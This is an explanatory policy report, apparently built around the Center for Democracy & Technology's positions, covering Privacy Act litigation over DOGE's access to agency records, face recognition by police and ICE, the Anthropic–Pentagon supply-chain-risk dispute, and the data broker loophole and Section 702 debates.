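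These are the positions of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) as an organization, and its staff made much of the public case for them. A March 2025 CDT newsletter reported that Laird had discussed DOGE's access to IRS databases on ABC. The same issue listed Givens as a commentator on the Paris AI summit and the author of an article about the Munich Security Conference. It would be wrong to attribute the fact sheet's details to Givens personally, although they fit the concerns about linked databases in her 2023 testimony.

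### How the Privacy Act works

An agency may not disclose a record about a person without that person's written consent unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) explains the two exceptions that matter most here:

- **Need to know.** An agency may share a record with its own officers and employees who need it to do their jobs.
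- **Routine use.** An agency may share a record for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for, if it has described that use in a public notice in the Federal Register.

The Act covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name, number or other identifier. It protects citizens and lawful permanent residents, so someone in the country on a student visa has no rights under it.

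Suppose a woman who is a US citizen receives disability benefits. Her Social Security file contains her medical history, earnings and bank account number, and she has never consented to its disclosure. Whether the agency can share the file depends on who wants it:

| Who wants the file | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A claims examiner deciding her benefits | Allowed, because the examiner is an employee who needs it |
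| A DOGE staff member on loan to the agency | Disputed, because the person may not count as an employee or need her file |
| An immigration officer at DHS | Allowed only through a compatible routine use or another exception, such as a formal law enforcement request |
| A political group checking voter rolls | Neither of the two main exceptions appears to fit |

If the agency breaks these rules, the woman can sue for damages. She must show that the violation was intentional or willful and that she suffered "actual damages." If she does, she receives at least $1,000. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that "actual damages" covers only financial loss, so she may recover nothing if a stranger reads her medical history but she loses no money.

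She also can't use the Privacy Act to get an order stopping the disclosure. Unions and other groups can't sue under the Act, because it gives that right only to individuals. Most plaintiffs challenging DOGE have therefore used the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts block unlawful agency actions.

### The government's defense

The administration argued that DOGE staff had become employees of the agencies where they worked and that they needed broad access to records because their assignment was broad. Anyone looking for improper payments has to see payments, and may not know in advance which records will matter.

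Pooling data can also help catch fraud that is hard to see in separate databases. If a criminal uses one stolen Social Security number to claim unemployment benefits in five states, each claim may look normal to the state that receives it, and only someone who can compare claims across the states will notice the fraud. The ACLU (2025) accepts that sharing federal data can bring benefits, but it would prefer to build on pilot projects from the first Trump administration that linked particular datasets for a defined purpose.

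The five-state example supports that approach better than it supports the access DOGE received. An investigator could find the duplicate claims by comparing numbers, dates and states, without seeing anyone's diagnosis. Farritor's unused access at HHS suggests that officials did not always wait for a specific need before opening a system, but it doesn't prove this, since an investigator might reasonably request access and later find it unnecessary.

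### How the courts have ruled

The first dispute was about standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show a concrete injury before a court will hear their case. In August 2025, a panel of the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states vacated Boardman's injunction. The panel doubted that the plaintiffs had standing, partly because each person's information was just one row among millions. It also reasoned that a plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning each of five independent issues has only about a 24% chance of winning all five.

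The full US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected both arguments in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Nine of fifteen judges found that the plaintiffs probably had standing. They compared DOGE to a janitor in a psychiatrist's office who reads a patient's private journal, which harms the patient even if others in the office have good reason to read it. The judges also told trial courts not to multiply probabilities in this way.

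The plaintiffs still lost their preliminary injunction, which the Supreme Court had already suspended in 2025. Three of the nine judges joined the other six in vacating it, reasoning that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, because a court could later award damages or order DOGE staff to destroy the data. The other six relied mainly on the Supreme Court's earlier decision.

The three judges' reasoning about remedies is open to question, because damages may be unavailable to people who lost privacy but no money, and a court can't easily order the destruction of copies that the agency can't find. But the judges could not consider the January 2026 admissions, because they had to review the record as it stood when the trial judge issued the injunction. They called the admissions "alarming" and left her free to consider them.

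In April 2026, Judge Ellen Hollander let the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE had ignored her earlier limits on access, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. On June 26, she refused to withdraw that order, according to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026).

The central question in the case over HHS and Labor remains undecided. On March 31, 2026, Judge John Bates held that the unions had standing, but he declined to rule for either side without a trial because important facts were in dispute. He rejected a separate claim that DOGE had exceeded its legal powers. Another judge in Washington has allowed federal employees to pursue a proposed class action under the Privacy Act itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to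 Move Forward* (2026).

The government's clearest defeat came on October 20, 2026, when Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had violated two parts of the Privacy Act, one restricting disclosure and one requiring agencies to keep records secure. Trujillo (2026) reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that Cote also found no support in the record for the claim that modernization had prompted OPM to grant DOGE such sweeping access. This finding is strong evidence against the government's defense at OPM, but it doesn't settle what access staff needed at other agencies.

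The ruling came 21 months after OPM began disclosing the data. By then, many of the DOGE staff had left and OPM had withdrawn their access. According to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026), the plaintiffs want any remaining copies deleted, the government argues that no further relief is needed, and Cote has yet to decide.

### Does pooled data lead to wrongful decisions?

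In addition to its privacy objection, CDT argues that combining records for automated use will lead to wrong decisions about people. This could plausibly happen. Suppose a man earns $24,000 between January and June, loses his job, and applies for food stamps in September. His tax record will correctly show $24,000 for the year. But if software divides that by twelve, it will calculate an income of $2,000 a month, and he may be accused of hiding it. MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, made this kind of error with quarterly wages.

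The best federal example may be SAVE, a DHS system that helps officials check whether immigrants and naturalized citizens qualify for benefits. In late 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that using it to check voters could disenfranchise eligible people and even get them investigated for voting. A record that lists someone as a noncitizen becomes wrong when that person naturalizes, unless someone updates it.

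This was a warning about what could happen in voting, not benefits. None of the rulings or admissions about DOGE links the data it obtained to a wrongful benefits decision. CDT's argument about pooled data is reasonable given what happened in Michigan, but for federal benefits it is still a prediction.

Congress addressed this risk in a 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act. As The New Republic explains, agencies that match records between databases must notify the people affected and verify the information before acting against them. In the food stamp example, a caseworker who followed that rule would ask the man when he had earned the money and clear up the discrepancy before cutting his benefits.

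### Proposals to change the law

Democratic senators introduced the Privacy Act Modernization Act in 2025 to strengthen the 1974 law. In February 2026, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a more detailed plan, *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*. It recommends protecting more people, letting courts order agencies to stop violations, and recognizing nonfinancial harms. These changes would address the main weaknesses that the DOGE cases exposed. The woman in the earlier example could then go to court to protect her medical history before anyone used it against her.

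Trahan would also replace the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions with a list of permitted purposes. Every claims examiner relies on the need-to-know exception, but examiners could still open a file to decide a claim under the new list. An official who wanted millions of files would have to identify a permitted purpose, and "efficiency" might not be specific enough. Much would depend on how Congress wrote the list, because a broad entry for detecting fraud could restore most of the access that DOGE had.

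The plan is also meant to reduce paperwork. Trahan argues that the current law makes harmless uses of data needlessly difficult while dangerous ones escape proper scrutiny, so she would base the requirements on how risky each use is. She intends the proposals for the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

The Privacy Act binds only federal agencies, so even a stronger version would leave state agencies uncovered. Florida, Iowa and Oklahoma were among the states that set up their own versions of DOGE in 2025, and their residents must rely mostly on state law to limit what these bodies do with their records. States also hold much of the data that federal agencies want. *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026), a CDT presentation for California's privacy regulator, identifies two ways federal agencies obtain personal information, through state administrative records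 and by buying it from data brokers.

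## AI surveillance by police, immigration and military agencies

Data brokers compile personal information from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, and sell it to customers that include federal agencies. CDT has argued that AI makes the agencies' purchases far more dangerous to privacy. Much of this argument comes from CDT's staff and court filings. Givens's 2023 testimony did not cover law enforcement's use of AI, except in a footnote that said it "raises significant risks of harm" and cited a statement on face recognition from more than 40 civil society groups. In 2026, she signed a letter to Congress about military AI.

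### Face recognition by police

Benefits programs check a face against one photo, but police trying to identify a stranger search a whole database, which creates many more chances for error. For example, a database might hold 10 million faces, and the software might wrongly match two different people once in every million comparisons. Each search would then return about ten innocent people, plus the culprit if he is in the database.

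Police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after face recognition misidentified them, according to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). That figure covers only publicly known cases, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody has published how many searches police have run.

CDT says police should get a warrant before a face search, use the technology only for serious crimes, and never arrest anyone on a match alone. The rule on arrests addresses the 12 cases most directly, but only if the additional evidence is independent of the match. A witness who sees the look-alike's photo may well pick him out, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the culprit.

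A warrant would do less to prevent false matches, because the judge approves the search before anyone knows the result. It would mainly stop police from identifying people they have no good reason to suspect, such as everyone at a protest. Limiting searches to serious crimes would reduce the number of false matches, but police would lose useful leads in some less serious cases.

### Immigration enforcement

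Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to run face recognition only as part of investigations. In 2025 it began using the technology in the field. Jake Laperruque, who works on surveillance at CDT, called this a risk for "anyone walking down the street" in *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* (2025). An officer on the street may have to decide within minutes whether to detain someone, which leaves less time than an investigator in an office has to compare a possible match with other records.

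ICE officers photograph people with an app called Mobile Fortify, according to Tech Policy Press' *How ICE Will Spy on Protesters*. People can't opt out, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years, according to EPIC (2026). EPIC has endorsed the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban immigration officers from using face recognition and other biometric identification. A ban may be simpler than adapting CDT's rules for police. Many immigration violations are civil matters, so limiting face recognition to serious crimes would already exclude much of what ICE does.

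The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), uses AI to capture or recognize faces in more than 25 ways, according to a report covered in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. Nearly half of those uses belong to a system that checks travelers entering or leaving the country, so the total is a poor measure of how often officers scan people on the street. The department has also proposed prototype smart glasses to identify people during immigration enforcement.

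Immigration agencies use other surveillance tools besides face recognition. CBP uses a program that analyzes drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search, and ICE uses AI to find leads. University of Michigan STPP's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026) also describes license plate readers, software that breaks into phones, and the combination of records from different government databases. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) reports that witnesses at an unofficial hearing held by two members of Congress in July 2026 described these systems as increasingly connected. These accounts come from critics of ICE and are better evidence of what the agency can do than of how often it makes mistakes.

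### Anthropic and the Pentagon

CDT's most detailed statement on AI surveillance came out of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human oversight.

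Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and on February 26 the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude products it considers vulnerable to threats such as spying or sabotage. The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

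Givens signed the letter to Congress on March 5 as head of CDT, along with retired military officers, technology executives and a former CIA director. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the text. The signers objected to using a power meant for foreign threats against an American company, and they supported both of Anthropic's limits. But they wrote that defining and enforcing such limits "should be the responsibility of Congress," and asked for laws on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because this is a joint letter, its wording may not be Givens's own.

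### The argument in the CDT and ACLU brief

On March 16, CDT and the ACLU filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Samir Jain, Laperruque and Greg Nojeim signed for CDT. They focused on why a promise to use AI lawfully would not prevent mass surveillance, and said autonomous weapons were beyond the brief's scope.

US military and intelligence agencies already buy data on people's locations and web browsing. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought access to a tool that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and follow one of them elsewhere. The company X-Mode paid app developers to include its tracking code, and sold military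 customers data from a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Several military agencies also bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

AI matters because it can help identify people in purchased datasets, which may contain the movements of thousands of phones without names or numbers. A phone that is at one house every night and at one school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house, and property records and a staff list could supply the name. The same location data might then show the teacher's visits to a mosque, a psychiatrist or a union meeting.

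A human analyst could work this out too, but if each identification took an hour, 10,000 phones would take about five years of full-time work. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI can do it faster than any human and at scale, while adding browsing records and social media posts to each profile. That is easy to believe given what current models can do. The brief has less evidence that the Pentagon was doing it, and the two groups concede that the public knows relatively little about how the government uses these tools.

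The next step in the argument is that no statute forbids the purchase. If an agency demands a customer's messages from a communications company, it needs a warrant, court order or subpoena. It can avoid that requirement by buying data from a broker, which is why critics call this the data broker loophole. The brief goes through the rules that might have closed it:

| Rule | Why it doesn't stop the purchase |
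|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act (1986) | Covers demands to communications and remote computing providers, but not data brokers |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Regulates several kinds of surveillance and searches, but doesn't explicitly cover purchases from brokers |
| Pentagon intelligence manual (2016) | Lets staff collect "publicly available" information they reasonably believe necessary, and counts anything the public can buy as publicly available |
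| Intelligence agencies' framework (2024) | Tells agencies to limit sensitive data as far as feasible, but only so far as their mission allows |

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that it doesn't cover some records people share with a business, such as a bank. The Court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that the government needed a warrant to demand seven days of a person's phone location history. It seems to raise the same problem for the government to buy a longer history.

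The agencies disagree. The DIA called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that gathering intelligence may be a special case, or that the broker can consent to the sale on the customer's behalf. The consent theory seems weak, because a phone company's willingness to hand over the records would not have settled *Carpenter*. Still, the brief doesn't cite a Supreme Court ruling on purchases, so it makes a stronger case that the law is unsettled than that the agencies are wrong.

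People rarely get the chance to challenge this surveillance. Someone whose phone an agency has tracked may never find out, whereas someone who loses a benefit at least knows that the payments have stopped, even if the notice is poor. In criminal cases, investigators sometimes recreate the evidence from another source to hide how they first got it. In civil cases, the government argues that plaintiffs can't show they were watched, and if they can show it, the government may invoke state secrets.

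The paper also uses history to explain why the word "lawful" deserves distrust. Congress had let the government demand records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government secretly interpreted this to include records of nearly every domestic phone call, on the theory that a few might later prove useful. AI makes a similar argument easier to imagine, because an agency could say it needs everyone's data to find hidden patterns.

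### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that it wanted AI only for lawful uses, and that existing law therefore already set the limits. The brief answers this well on purchased data, where the law sets few limits and the agencies interpret the ones that exist. OMB's safeguards for federal AI exempt national security systems, so they don't help either. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum telling agencies to adopt AI for national security faster. It says that their use should be consistent with constitutional rights and privacy law, which EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses as lip service.

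A second argument is that a supplier should not decide military policy. Joel Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that operations become uncertain when an essential vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses." He has a point, since a commander can't stop mid-operation to check whether a contract allows the next step.

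However, this is mainly a reason to choose another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. It objects that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its views, using a law designed to stop sabotage by hostile actors. Givens's letter also partly agrees with Thayer, because its signers wanted the limits to be set by Congress rather than in a contract negotiation.

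Company rules are a weak substitute for legislation because another vendor can accept "any lawful use" and a company can change its own terms. CDT and the ACLU also noted reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That data can include Americans' messages, so the company's definition of mass surveillance may have been narrower than CDT's.

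### How the courts ruled

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's justification as "slim."

The appeals court in Washington, where CDT had filed, ruled differently. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the other two judges upheld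 it on September 25 over her dissent, finding that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for broadening the meaning of a supply-chain risk and creating uncertainty for contractors.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the judges may be more cautious about military procurement. Even a win for Anthropic would not close the data broker loophole,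 because the case is about the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier.

### Closing the data broker loophole

In announcing its brief with CDT, the ACLU quoted Jain's warning that combining purchased data with AI would expand the Pentagon's surveillance powers "exponentially." Both groups support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed the bill in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it, as Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, points out.

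Opponents ask why the government shouldn't buy data that any company can buy. The Brennan Center replies that a company can't arrest, deport or tax people, or deny them public benefits. Opponents also warn that China could still buy the data. That is a good reason to restrict the brokers' sales to everyone, but China's access doesn't make it safer for an American agency to track Americans without a warrant.

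*Carpenter* suggests that a court would require a warrant for the phone location data described in the brief. If so, the act would apply to that data. It would not stop an agency from using AI on records it already holds, including those that agencies have pooled since 2025. The AI surveillance law that Givens and her fellow signers requested would have to cover those records too.

In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict these purchases. Its law generally requires state and local agencies to use a legal process, such as a warrant, to get sensitive data like a person's precise location. But it can't bind federal agencies, so ICE could still buy the location of a phone in Montana.

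In Congress, reformers tried to attach the purchase ban to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes their messages with Americans, and the agencies can later search for a particular American's messages. CDT wants them to get a warrant before doing so. In an April statement to Congress, Laperruque (2025) reported that the FBI had searched for more than 57,000 identifiers belonging to Americans and other US persons in 2023. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, counted more than 13,000 known searches across the government in 2024, but warned that the FBI had not tracked all of its searches. The two figures measure different things, so they don't prove that searches fell by three-quarters.

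A renewal bill in April 2026 would have extended Section 702 for three years without requiring a warrant, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*. Other bills would have added new protections. Members of the conservative Freedom Caucus supported one of these, from Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, according to POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*.

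None of these bills had become law when Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The House had rejected a short extension the day before, by 198 votes to 218, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). Privacy reform was not the only reason the extension failed, because Democrats were refusing to renew the law until President Trump replaced the acting director of national intelligence. The expiration left the data broker loophole open, since agencies don't need Section 702 to buy data.
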